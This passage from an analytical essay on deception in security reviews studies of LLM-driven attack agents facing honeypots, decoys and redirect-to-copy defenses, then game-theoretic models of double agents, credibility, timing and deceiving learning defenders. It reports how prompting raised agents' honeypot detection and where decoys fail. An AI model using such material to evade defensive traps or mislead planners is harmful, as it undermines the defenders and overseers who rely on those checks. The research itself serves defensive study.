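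An optimizing attacker would not have shown this distraction effect. Participants could mark as many lines as they liked, so a decoy gave them no reason to stop marking the real weakness. In a live attack, where each attempt takes time, a decoy could distract even a perfect optimizer that couldn't tell it from a real weakness. The questionnaire measured what participants noticed and wanted to try, so the effect in a real attack might be larger or smaller.

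### AI agents that know about honeypots

Evidence from actual attacks on honeypots is limited. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a "data desert" in research on honeypots that use language models, where most studies rely on simple automated attacks from the internet or on small user tests. They argue that researchers should test these honeypots against AI agents, which are more capable than scripts but easier to deceive than skilled people.

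Cordeiro and colleagues used ordinary honeypots in their experiment. They ran an attack program controlled by one of three open language models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, with 27 to 32 billion parameters) on 11 network layouts, and repeated the whole cycle 12 times. With two other attack programs included for comparison, this produced 1,544 reports.

The main comparison uses 792 of these runs, divided equally between unaware and aware agents. Both groups had the same models, tools and targets, and only the prompt differed. The unaware agents received the raw results of their scans. The aware agents also received explanations of known signs of honeypots and a rule for classifying what they found. Some of the figures below combine results that the paper gives separately for each model and service.

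| | Unaware agents | Aware agents |
|---|---|---|
| All honeypots correctly identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Fake login servers identified | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Fake industrial systems identified | 91 of 864 (11%) | 838 of 864 (97%) |
| Real login servers called honeypots | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than a lack of evidence, limited the unaware agents. Their software recorded the known signs of a honeypot separately from the agents' judgments. On the fake industrial systems, these signs were present in 853 of 857 cases for the unaware agents and in all 861 for the aware ones. The unaware agents therefore had the evidence but seldom connected it with honeypots, much like the attackers in the hypergame models.

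The prompt may have supplied more than "framing." In Bayesian terms, both groups made the same observation, but only the aware group knew how likely a honeypot was to produce it. Elsewhere, Cordeiro and colleagues describe the difference as a gap in the models' knowledge.

The experiment doesn't show what a warning alone would do, because no group received only a warning. The closest evidence comes from the end of each run, when the agents said what they would do next and then answered again after learning that honeypots were present. The unaware agents switched to avoiding 23 percent of the targets they had planned to attack, and the aware agents 40 percent. These targets included real services, so the agents may have passed up some genuine opportunities, but the paper doesn't report real services and honeypots separately.

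The overall jump from 19 to 97 percent is also a flawed measure because the test network contained no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial system a honeypot would always have been right. The login servers provide a fairer test because half of them were real. Unaware agents found 68 percent of the honeypots among these servers, while aware agents found 98 percent and raised fewer false alarms.

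Even this smaller improvement would greatly increase the number of decoys needed to deter attacks. With the payoffs from the earlier counting example, the defender would need about 6 decoys per real server against the unaware agents and about 95 against the aware ones. The second figure is rough because it is based on only three missed honeypots.

Honeypots can also slow attackers down. PentestGPT, one of the two comparison programs, had no special knowledge of deception and reached a verdict on only 38 percent of the honeypots. With one model it averaged about 148 minutes per run, while the unaware version of the main program averaged about 5. Deception probably does not explain the whole delay, since PentestGPT's tools were poorly suited to industrial systems and it also failed to classify 43 of the 144 real login servers.

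In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) make this cost part of the agent's decision. Their agent has a fixed budget for using its language model and faces 20 computers, 8 of which are honeypots. It gives each computer a score that resembles the expected payoff in the counting example. The score adds the severity of the computer's weakness, weighted by the evidence that the computer is real, and subtracts a penalty, weighted by the evidence that it is fake. The score falls as the agent spends more of its budget on that computer. Xie and colleagues report that agents following this policy used their budgets effectively. By design, the policy makes a language model behave more like the optimizing attacker in the game-theoretic models.

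### Removing a weakness or adding a trap

If attacks stop after a defender replaces a weak point with a trap, removing the weak point may be the whole cause. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separates the effect of removing the weak point from the effect of adding the trap in an experiment with decoy credentials.

The target was a small web service that let clients export its records if they had a secret key. In the baseline condition, a debugging page leaked the real key. In the second condition the page was gone, and in the third it showed a fake key. Any client that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes. The attacker, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, had instructions on where to look and 20 sessions in each condition.

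| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker exported the records | Sessions in which it lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Displays a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all the measured prevention. Deception added detection, because the fake key identified the attacking client and let the defense cut it off. The experiment could not have shown whether deception also prevents thefts, since removing the leak had already reduced them to zero. With 20 sessions per condition, the attacker's true success rate against either defense could still be as high as 16 percent.

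Deception could prevent more where the defender has not found the real weakness. Ghifiardi tested that situation only in an earlier exploratory run, which placed decoys alongside the real leak. A model with 9.7 billion parameters faced each of two setups in one session. Both times it ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Two sessions are very little evidence, but the behavior makes sense for an optimizer, which gains nothing by exploring further once it has a working route.

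In a test on Google's cloud service, a login to a honeypot triggered an alarm, and the system refused the attacker's next export about 0.3 seconds after the login began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

In another trial, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake key, used that instead and lost its access. If a company's own AI agents pick up any credential that looks useful, a honeypot alarm becomes weaker evidence of a break-in.

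### Moving the attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) left the weaknesses in place and diverted the attacker instead. Before each attack, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read the source code of a web application and planned a set of fake pages and credentials. It also listed the places an attacker was likely to target, without knowing which vulnerability the test would involve. When a client touched a decoy or attacked one of the listed places, a router sent all the client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which held a fake secret.

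One attacker was Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real break-ins, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both attacked 40 applications with known critical vulnerabilities, and ARTEX also attacked 20 others that had not been used to design the defense. The last column shows an augmented defense, in which a language model added decoys during the attack and the router followed stricter rules.

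| Attacker | Real applications compromised, no defense | With planned decoys and a copy | With the augmented defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 attacks on the first set with planned decoys produced no valid result, but excluding them doesn't change the overall finding. For the applications that ARTEX had compromised without a defense, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate against the planned decoys has an upper limit of 11.6 percent.

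With the planned decoys, ARTEX still exploited 26 of the 60 applications, compared with 35 without a defense, but all 26 successes were on the copy. Preparation cost a little over $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes for a typical application.

It is unclear how much of this protection comes from deception. The router identified ARTEX in 28 of the 51 valid runs with planned decoys because ARTEX attacked one of the listed places, and in the other 23 through a fake page or a similar lure. More than half of the identifications therefore needed no decoy, and a conventional filter might have stopped those attacks by refusing the requests. Roh and colleagues did not test such a filter, so their results can't show that diverting an attacker is better than blocking it.

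However, a copy can mislead an attacker about what the attack achieved. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 120 attacks on defended applications, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working exploit. Opus 4.8 didn't submit a planted secret in any of its 80 attacks. The two attackers had different instructions and software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the underlying models' ability.

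Other systems leave the real application within reach and try to make a decoy more attractive. *AgentSnare* (2026) draws the attacker toward a fake computer that a language model creates during the attack. Roh and colleagues report that no attacker exploited a real application in tests on 15 of the same 40, chosen at random. They also cite AgentTrap, which places decoys next to the real weakness and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. As in Ghifiardi's first model, most attackers still found the real route.

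### From awareness to rational action

The warned red-teamers seem to have fallen short of the rational attacker in the models. The aware AI agents came closer, at least in their beliefs. But the red-teamers received one vague sentence, while the agents received detailed instructions. No experiment has given both the same information, so these results don't show that AI agents use warnings better than people do.

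Correct beliefs also don't guarantee good decisions. In 10 of its attacks, ARTEX described something it had found as a decoy or trap, and in 5 of those it still reported another planted secret as genuine. In one case, it decided that an administrator's password was fake, then reported a planted key from the same file. A Bayesian who found one fake in a file would normally trust the rest of it less. Roh and colleagues compare this with a questionnaire study by Prinos and colleagues, in which agents kept acting on traps they had already identified.

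Awareness may have played some part in Roh and colleagues' results, but they couldn't measure its effect because they instructed every attacker, including those facing no defense, to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts. None of the attackers had a method for detecting deception, and they didn't test attackers that could avoid the router by changing their network identity.

The models' central prediction, that enough decoys will make an informed attacker withdraw, remains untested. Attackers in these trials had a task to complete and lost little except time or access when they hit a decoy. A real intruder might stay away to avoid exposing a valuable method of attack, but these attackers had no such reason to withdraw.

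The trials with aware agents also gave the defender no chance to respond. Cordeiro and colleagues tested existing honeypots against agents that already knew their weaknesses, and they say the next step is to harden honeypots against such agents. In the signaling models, the defender would change its disguises once attackers learned to recognize them. If redesigned login honeypots brought the aware agents' detection rate back down to 68 percent, the defender in the counting example would again need only about 6 decoys per server. None of these studies tested whether such a redesign is possible, what it would cost or how quickly the agents would adapt to it.

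## The double agent and the price of credibility

A double agent must keep the same enemy's trust for months or years, while a honeypot may only have to fool an intruder once. To keep that trust, the agent has to send reports that turn out to be true, so the deceiver must give the enemy useful information before telling the final lie.

The classic case is the British Double-Cross system of the Second World War. British intelligence caught German spies in Britain and persuaded them to keep reporting to Germany under British control. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, managed what they sent. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who worked on the committee, wrote an internal report in 1945 that was published in 1972 as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. In it he writes that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country."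 According to HistoryNet, the British became sure of this by July 1942, mainly from decoded German intelligence reports. Intercepted messages also showed them how the Germans received each agent's reports, so they could see whether a deception was working.

Much of what the agents sent was "chicken feed," information that kept them credible without revealing anything important. Deceiving the Germans about Allied plans came last on the committee's list of seven aims. The others included catching new spies, learning about German codes, and inferring German plans from the questions the agents received. The committee also built up the agents' credibility for moments when they could play a more decisive part. The agents helped persuade the Germans of Operation Fortitude's story and confused them about the results of German missile attacks on London.

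### Building trust with the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, asks when a receiver should trust a source whose motives are uncertain. The source may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. A claim to be a friend proves nothing, so a source can become credible only by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information.

A two-round game shows how this works. In each round, a planner chooses between two ports, North and South, which are equally likely to be right. It gains the stake if it chooses correctly and loses the stake otherwise. The stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. A source who knows the right port names one of the two. The source is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wins whatever the planner loses. After each round, the planner learns whether the report was true.

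Suppose the planner is 80 percent sure that the source is a friend, so it follows the first report. An enemy that lies immediately wins the first stake of 1, but the planner ignores it in the second round. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1, then lies and wins the second stake of 10, for a net gain of 9. Telling the truth first is better for the enemy whenever the second stake is more than twice the first, because the enemy both gives the planner the first stake and passes up the chance to win it.

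All enemies therefore tell the truth in the first round, as a friend would, so the planner learns nothing about the source's motives. It is still 80 percent sure that the source is a friend. A good record is weak evidence of friendship if enemies also have a reason to build one.

The planner can learn more when it starts out less trusting. Suppose it is only 40 percent sure. If every enemy told the truth first, the planner would still think the source was probably an enemy, and the truth would have bought nothing. In equilibrium, some enemies lie immediately and others wait:

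| Out of 100 sources | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 friends | True | True |
| 40 enemies | True | False |
| 20 enemies | False | Planner ignores it |

A source that passes the first round is a friend with probability one-half, so the planner is indifferent between following its second report and doing the opposite. The planner follows the report 60 percent of the time and does the opposite 40 percent of the time. An enemy that waits until the second round to lie loses 1 in the first round, then expects to win 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 in the second. Its net gain is 1, the same as from lying immediately.

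The planner gains 0.6 on average from listening, although most of its sources are enemies. Crooked Timber's *Gentlemen don't read other gentlemen's mail, yet again* argues that spies are useless, even when their information is correct, if counterspies can produce misleading information most of the time. In the two-round game, this is true if fewer than a quarter of the sources are friends. A planner acts on a report only if it thinks the report is at least 50 percent likely to be true, so confirming such a report can at most double the planner's confidence in the source. If that confidence starts below one-quarter, two rounds are too few to raise it above one-half.

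Spies who confirm one another's reports may still be deceiving the planner, because the enemy may control all of them. If the planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this, agreement among ten spies can't make the planner more than 90 percent sure that the enemy doesn't control them all, unless controlled spies would be less likely to agree than genuine ones. A single committee wrote the reports of all the German agents in Britain, so it could make them agree whenever it liked.

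The betrayal usually ends the relationship. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in models of reputation, in which a source builds trust early and then destroys it by exploiting it. But a false report can also be an honest mistake. In *Political Correctness*, for example, the adviser sees only a noisy signal of the truth. If friends are wrong 10 percent of the time and an enemy would certainly lie in this report, a planner that was 95 percent sure its source was a friend would still be 66 percent sure after finding the report false. A trusted double agent may therefore be able to lie more than once.

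### When to use the agent

The handler of a double agent must choose between using him now, perhaps on something minor, and waiting for higher stakes at the risk that he is discovered first. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, finds the same choice in the use of cracked codes, spies and new weapons. In his model, the handler knows the current stakes but not future ones. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the agent as soon as the stakes exceed it.

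Suppose the stake in each period is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the deception works only once. If the owner waits, the agent survives to the next period with probability s. The owner should use the agent whenever the current stake is above V, the value of waiting.

In the next period, the stake is below V with probability V. The owner then waits again, which is worth V. With probability 1 − V the stake is above V, and it then averages (1 + V)/2. An agent who reaches the next period is therefore worth

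V × V + (1 − V) × (1 + V)/2 = (1 + V²)/2.

He reaches it with probability s, so

V = s(1 + V²)/2.

The solution is V = (1 − √(1 − s²)) / s.

| Chance of surviving each period of waiting | Use the agent when the stake exceeds | Average stake when used | Chance of losing him unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 6% |

Waiting for a very high stake can be as wasteful as using the agent immediately. With a survival rate of 0.9, an owner who waits for a stake above 0.9 loses the agent unused 47 percent of the time and gets an average of 0.5. Using him in the first period, whatever the stake, gives the same average, while the best threshold gives 0.70. Axelrod makes the same point with a dice game in which waiting costs money. On average, a player who stops at the first roll of three or more wins $8.25, but one who waits for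 a six loses $3.

The equation has no term for the truth that the owner gives away while waiting. If this costs c per period, the value of waiting becomes

V = s(1 + V²)/2 − c.

With s = 0.9, a loss of 0.05 per period lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.52, and a loss of 0.1 lowers it to 0.44. If the loss is 0.45 or more, the owner should use the agent immediately, however small the stake. The owner can also gain by waiting. If the Twenty Committee learned more from German questions than it gave away in its answers, it had a reason to wait longer. A gain of 0.03 per period would raise the threshold to 0.70.

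Running many agents together increases the risk of waiting. *Double Agent SNOW* describes the first member of the Double-Cross network, which eventually included more than a hundred agents. SNOW worked for both sides, and his loyalty is still uncertain. The British separated their agents so poorly that any one could have exposed many others. If each agent has a 99 percent chance of surviving a period, but the exposure of one exposes all, a network of ten survives with probability 0.90. Its owner should then use it at a stake of 0.63, instead of the 0.87 for a single agent.

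The survival rate may also fall with time. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models an agent whom two rival agencies both coerce into working for them. The arrangement lasts only while each agency's beliefs about him stay within certain limits. It must eventually collapse, partly because one agency keeps learning about him from his work. An owner who sees the survival rate falling should lower the threshold.

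*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the timing model to secret ways of breaking into computers and allows for repeated use. Persistence is the chance that the resource survives a period in which its owner doesn't use it, and stealth is the chance that it survives being used. Higher persistence favors waiting, and higher stealth favors using the resource sooner. In one example, the stakes run from 1 to 6 like the faces of a die and persistence is 80 percent. If stealth is only 10 percent, the owner should wait for a stake of at least 3. If stealth is also 80 percent, the owner should use the resource every time.

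A critic at the University of Kent objected that users of the model must guess some probabilities and measure things they can't measure. For software, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the known flaws in two web browsers over three years. A spymaster has no comparable data on an agent's chance of exposure. Even without exact numbers, though, if most events matter little and a few matter enormously, the threshold is high, and the owner should save the agent for one of those few.

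The agent's record is misleading because, below the threshold, a double agent sends the same true reports as a loyal one. Even a thousand minor successes don't help the target tell them apart. Axelrod suggests that leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

### How often a learner can be surprised

A target that learns from experience should not keep making the same mistake, and reputation theory quantifies this. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents a short proof that Olivier Gossner published in 2011. The proof applies to a Bayesian target that considers several strategies the other side may be following and gives the true one a prior weight of w.

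The target's probability for any sequence of events is an average over all these strategies. It therefore can't be less than w times the probability under the true strategy. Call the true probability of the whole sequence P and the target's probability Q. Then

Q ≥ wP, so ln(P/Q) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each encounter. The average of each term under the true strategy is the target's expected prediction error in that encounter. This error is zero if the target's probabilities are right and positive otherwise, so errors in different encounters can't cancel out. The total expected error over any number of encounters is at most ln(1/w).

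Suppose w is 1/1000, so the limit is ln(1000) = 6.91. If the true strategy makes an event certain and the target gives it a probability of only 10 percent, the error is ln(10) = 2.30. This can happen at most three times, because by Bayes' rule the target's weight on the true strategy rises tenfold each time the event occurs. The weight goes from 1/1000 to 1/100, then to 1/10, and then to 1, at which point the target is certain of the true strategy.

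| Prior weight on the true strategy | Most times the target can give 10% to a certain event | Most times it can give 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/1000 | 3 | 9 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 6 | 19 |

If the true strategy also involves chance, these limits hold on average. Similar results apply outside games. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) bounds the average error of an observer predicting any process. With w = 1/1000, the target's probabilities for a yes-or-no event can be wrong by at most about 6 percentage points on average over 1,000 encounters.

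Mailath and Samuelson use the bound to show how a firm can win over customers who doubt its quality. The same calculation limits how many true reports a target will reject while a deceiver builds credibility. Suppose a target assigns a probability of 1/1000 to a source always telling the truth, and acts on a report only if it thinks the report is more than 50 percent likely to be true. The target will then reject at most nine reports from a source that always tells the truth. These rejected reports do the deceiver little harm, since the target doesn't use them. The deceiver loses more from the true reports that the target believes.

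If the target can't check reports reliably, trust takes much longer to build. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, customers see a good signal two-thirds of the time when the firm makes an effort and one-third of the time when it doesn't. They learn so little from each signal that the limit on the number of doubtful customers rises from nine to an average of about 122.

Noise also makes a false reputation harder to keep. Mailath and Samuelson prove that, under certain conditions, observers who see only noisy signals eventually learn that a player is not committed to the behavior it has been imitating. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and a deceiver may need the reputation only until the end of a war.

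### When the limit does not help

The bound counts errors without regard to the harm they cause. Suppose a target gives a weight of 999/1000 to "this source always tells the truth" and 1/1000 to "this source tells the truth until the invasion and then lies." Both strategies predict the same reports before the invasion, so the weights don't change. The target therefore gives the lie a probability of 1/1000. Its error in that one encounter is exactly ln(1000), the most the bound allows in total. The target never trusts the source again, but by then it has lost the most important battle.

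Like Kerridge's bound on single decisions, this one sets no limit for a target that gives the truth no weight. Mailath and Samuelson stress the more encouraging point that the other strategies don't matter. A target can consider any number of absurd ones and still learn, provided that it gives the true one some weight.

Changing methods can have nearly the same effect as using a strategy the target has never considered. Suppose a deceiver picks one of ten methods at random for each encounter, and the target knows all ten and correctly gives each a probability of 10 percent. The target has no pattern to learn. After n encounters, the sequence of methods used had a prior weight of only 1 in 10ⁿ, so the limit allows n surprises of this size. If the deceiver instead switches methods according to a fixed rule, and the target gives that rule some weight, the limit applies again.

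Learning can also fail if the target is unsure what produces its evidence. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) studies a long-lived player whose opponents don't know how its actions produce the signals they see. The standard reputation result can then break down, leaving the player much worse off than if its opponents believed in its commitment. An honest source may therefore fail to earn trust no matter how consistently it behaves.

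### Perfect records and shared experience

A planning program could keep a perfect record of every report it has received, and many copies could share that record. The effects of this have to be inferred from the models above.

Perfect memory should help against a deceiver that repeats a method. A staff that forgets old cases, or replaces its experienced officers, may fall for the same trick again. A program that remembers everything stays within the limit for as long as it runs. But perfect memory alone doesn't expose a double agent who has never lied. The program also needs records of other trusted sources who began lying when the stakes became high, and it has to treat those cases as relevant to its present source.

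Planners who share their results should make fewer mistakes in total. Suppose a thousand planners each give the true strategy a weight of 1/1000. Working separately, each could three times assign a probability of only 10 percent to an event that was certain to happen, for a total of 3,000 mistakes. If they shared every result before the next encounter, the group could make only three such mistakes.

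A deceiver that expects this would treat each method as usable only once. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, sharing lowers stealth, which favors waiting for higher stakes. Because any copy that notices something wrong can warn the rest, sharing may also lower persistence, which favors acting sooner. If ten copies each have a 1 percent chance of noticing in a given period, the deception survives that period with probability 0.90, as with the ten linked agents. Overall, sharing could lead the deceiver to act either later or sooner.

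Copies can't learn from one another during a simultaneous attack. If they have the same record and the same program, a lie that deceives one will probably deceive them all. A deceiver facing a thousand linked planners therefore has good reason to save its best method and use it on all of them at once.

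## Deceiving planners trained by machine learning

Planning software can learn what an opponent wants from the opponent's past behavior. This helps a defender, because the best way to divide guards among targets depends on what the attacker wants. But the attacker chooses the behavior that the software learns from, and can use it to mislead the defender.

### An attacker that imitates another

A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can infer them by trying a series of patrol schedules and recording which target the attacker strikes under each. The attacker can mislead the defender by responding to every schedule as a different type of attacker would. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this imitative deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. The defender then correctly computes the best defense against the imitated type, rather than against the actual attacker.

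*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. The defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither side gains or loses anything.

If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then gains an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 by striking A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 by striking B. The defender can make the attacker prefer A, the better-guarded target, by guarding A very slightly less often.

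Now suppose the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker strikes A, which is consistent with its false identity, and gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

| Attacker's behavior | How often the defender guards A | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if both targets were worth 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

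The even split is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case loss. The defender could have calculated it without knowing anything about the attacker. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to its maximin strategy. If that strategy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, every optimal lie leads to it. In that case, the attacker can lie optimally by imitating an attacker who gains exactly what the defender loses.

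The attacker's deception makes the defender's data worthless, as in the zero-sum games. While the deception continues, the defender loses no more than it would have if it had learned nothing.

### The cost of staying in character

In the example, the attacker loses nothing by pretending once the defender has settled on the even split, because it can strike its favorite target without exposing the deception. A bolder lie reduces its payoff. Suppose the attacker pretends that B is worth 3 and A only 1. The defender then guards B three-quarters of the time and tilts the attacker's choice toward B. To keep up the pretense, the attacker has to strike B, which gains it only 0.25 on average.

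The attacker could then stop pretending and strike A, gaining 2.25 per attack. The defender would lose 0.75 each time, a worse result than if it had never tried to learn, but the switch would expose the lie. Compared with the modest lie, the attacker gives up 1.25 in each round of pretending and gains an extra 0.75 in each round after the switch. The bolder lie therefore benefits the attacker only if the defender takes at least five-thirds as long to react as the attacker spent misleading it. Gan, Guo and colleagues leave such switches out of their model, along with losses during the learning period.

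Deception can even help the player who is deceived. *Imitative Follower Deception* gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 2 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Without deception, the leader expects the follower to defect, so both defect. If the follower has convincingly imitated someone who prefers mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates. The follower has to cooperate too to keep up the imitation, so each loses only 1.

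### Making the lie expensive

A defender can exploit the fact that a deceptive attacker must keep acting like the type it imitates. In the two-target example, the defender could guard B only 49 percent of the time whenever it learns that the attacker values both targets equally. A genuine attacker of that type would strike B, so an imitator must strike B too. The imitator then gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

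This fix is too narrow, since the attacker can choose a slightly different lie. If it pretends that A is worth 1.1, the defender guards A about 52 percent of the time, and the attacker gains 1.43 by striking it. The defender therefore needs a policy that specifies its response to every type of attacker it might infer, and the attacker may know this policy.

Gan and colleagues work out such a policy for a ranger who can patrol one of two areas. The poacher is one of two equally likely types, depending on black-market prices. If both types behave honestly, the ranger's average payoff is 0.25. But one type can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by imitating the other, which lowers the ranger's average to 0.

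When the ranger learns that the poacher is of the type worth imitating, the best policy shifts the patrol probabilities very slightly, which steers the poacher to the second area instead of the first. The ranger loses 0.005 on average against genuine poachers of this type, but an imitator would have to hunt in the second area too, and would lose a third of a point on average there. The would-be imitator therefore prefers to be honest, and the ranger's average payoff recovers to 0.2475.

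Sometimes the defender should choose at random where to steer the attacker. In another example, poachers of one type value both areas equally, and each of two other types has a favorite. If the ranger always steers the first type to the same area, one of the other two types gains by imitating it. Choosing the area by coin toss removes this gain for both and raises the ranger's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

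In general Stackelberg games, no efficient algorithm can find even a reasonable approximation to the best policy unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the defender allows randomized policies and considers only those that make honesty the attacker's best choice.

The measured benefit depends on which lies are available. In random games, Gan, Xu and colleagues found that a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did almost as well as against an honest one, because some lies happened to help the leader. The harm to the leader grew with the number of possible follower types.

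Gan, Guo and colleagues measured what fraction of its payoff against an honest attacker a defender keeps when attackers can lie about their type, taking the type for which that fraction is lowest. In ordinary random games, the optimal policy was only slightly better than trusting the attacker. When the possible types always included one with interests directly opposed to the defender's, the optimal policy did much better and sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss from deception. A simpler policy, which needs no list of possible types, uses quantal response, the error-prone choice rule from the honeypot models. Its results usually fell between those of the other two. The second case is the relevant one for a military planner, who can hardly rule out an enemy with directly opposed interests.

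These policies often leave the attacker, who is the follower in the game, exactly indifferent, which would make them fragile if small errors mattered. In simulations with payoffs between −1 and 1, Gan, Xu and colleagues made the intended choice better for the follower by a set margin. A margin of 0.001 did not measurably reduce the leader's payoff, while a margin of 0.01 reduced it by 2 to 3 percent and a margin of 0.1 by 20 to 40 percent.

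### When only part of the record is false

Park rangers often can't tell which poacher left which traces, so a deceiver's attacks may be mixed with those of honest attackers. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha's *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* studies a defender who fits one quantal-response model to the whole record. The fitted λ, the model's measure of rationality, makes the attackers' predicted average payoff match the average in the data. A deceiver can raise the average in the data by always striking the most attractive target, or lower it by always striking the least attractive.

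Suppose one target is worth 1 to the attackers on average and the other is worth 0. With a true λ of 1, honest attackers choose the better target 73 percent of the time. A deceiver who makes one attack for every four honest ones can shift the better target's share of all recorded attacks to anywhere from about 58 to 78 percent, which puts the fitted λ anywhere from 0.34 to 1.29.

A defender that fits a value of 0.34 and knows that one attack in five is deceptive can infer that the true value is between 0 and 1. Butler and colleagues calculate this range by assuming that the deceiver chose the lie that served it best. The defender then plans for the worst value in the range.

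In simulations that averaged each setting over at least 200 random games, this countermeasure raised the defender's payoff and lowered the deceiver's. The advantage over a trusting defender grew as the deceiver's share of the attacks increased. However, the countermeasure requires the defender to know that share, and it assumes that the deceiver doesn't anticipate it. A deceiver that did would choose a different lie, and the defender's range could then miss the true value.

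### Learning how to respond to signals

A planner can also learn from experience without modeling its opponent. It records how well each action would have done after each kind of signal and favors the actions that would have done well. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, ask how much a sender can gain by choosing the signals such a planner receives. The sender does not commit to a strategy in advance and may change its signals at any time.

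The answer depends on what the learner's method guarantees. Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed rule would have done in hindsight, where a rule assigns one action to each signal. If the true situation in round t is ω_t, the signal is s_t, the learner's action is a_t and its payoff is v, then

regret = max over rules d of Σ [v(ω_t, d(s_t)) − v(ω_t, a_t)].

Swap regret is a more demanding measure because the alternative rule may also depend on what the learner did, as in "whenever I heard radio traffic and guarded North, I should have guarded South." The formula is the same except that d(s_t, a_t) replaces d(s_t). A method has low regret or low swap regret if the average per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

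Lin and Chen compare the sender's average payoff with the persuasion optimum, the most the sender could get by committing to a disclosure rule against a rational receiver.

- Against any learner with low regret, the sender can get close to the persuasion optimum by using one fixed disclosure rule. It needs to know a limit on the learner's regret but not the learner's exact method.
- Against a learner with low swap regret, the sender can't exceed the optimum by more than a vanishing amount, even if it knows the method and keeps changing its signals.
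- Some learners with low regret but high swap regret can give the sender much more than the optimum. This group includes many standard methods that are mean-based, meaning that they almost always choose actions whose past totals are at or near the top.

The first result offers a substitute for commitment. A sender that nobody would believe can follow one rule until the learner can tell from its own records what the signals mean. This may take a long time, because the sender's shortfall is only guaranteed to be at most proportional to the square root of the learner's average regret. If average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, as is usual, halving the upper bound on the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds.

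Like the apple seller with a pessimistic buyer, the sender has to give up a little of its payoff to give the learner a clear reason to act. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) points out that this only works if every action is the learner's single best choice in some situation. If an action is never strictly better than some other action, nothing the sender reveals can give the learner a clear reason to choose it.

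### A signal that changes its meaning

The third result depends on a game with two equally likely situations, A and B, and three actions, L, M and R. The table gives Lin and Chen's payoffs, with 0.1 in place of a small quantity in their proof.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | Receiver 0.1, sender 0 | Receiver −1, sender −2 | Receiver 0, sender −2 |
| Situation B | Receiver −1, sender 0 | Receiver 1, sender 0 | Receiver 0, sender 2 |

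The sender wants the receiver to choose R in situation B. But a rational receiver chooses R only if it thinks B is at most 50 percent likely, and the sender then loses at least as much in A as it gains in B. The persuasion optimum is therefore 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds. In each round, the receiver picks the action with the highest total payoff so far for the signal it sees. In the first 500 rounds, the sender is honest, showing red in situation A and blue in situation B. The receiver learns to choose L after red and M after blue, and the sender gets nothing.

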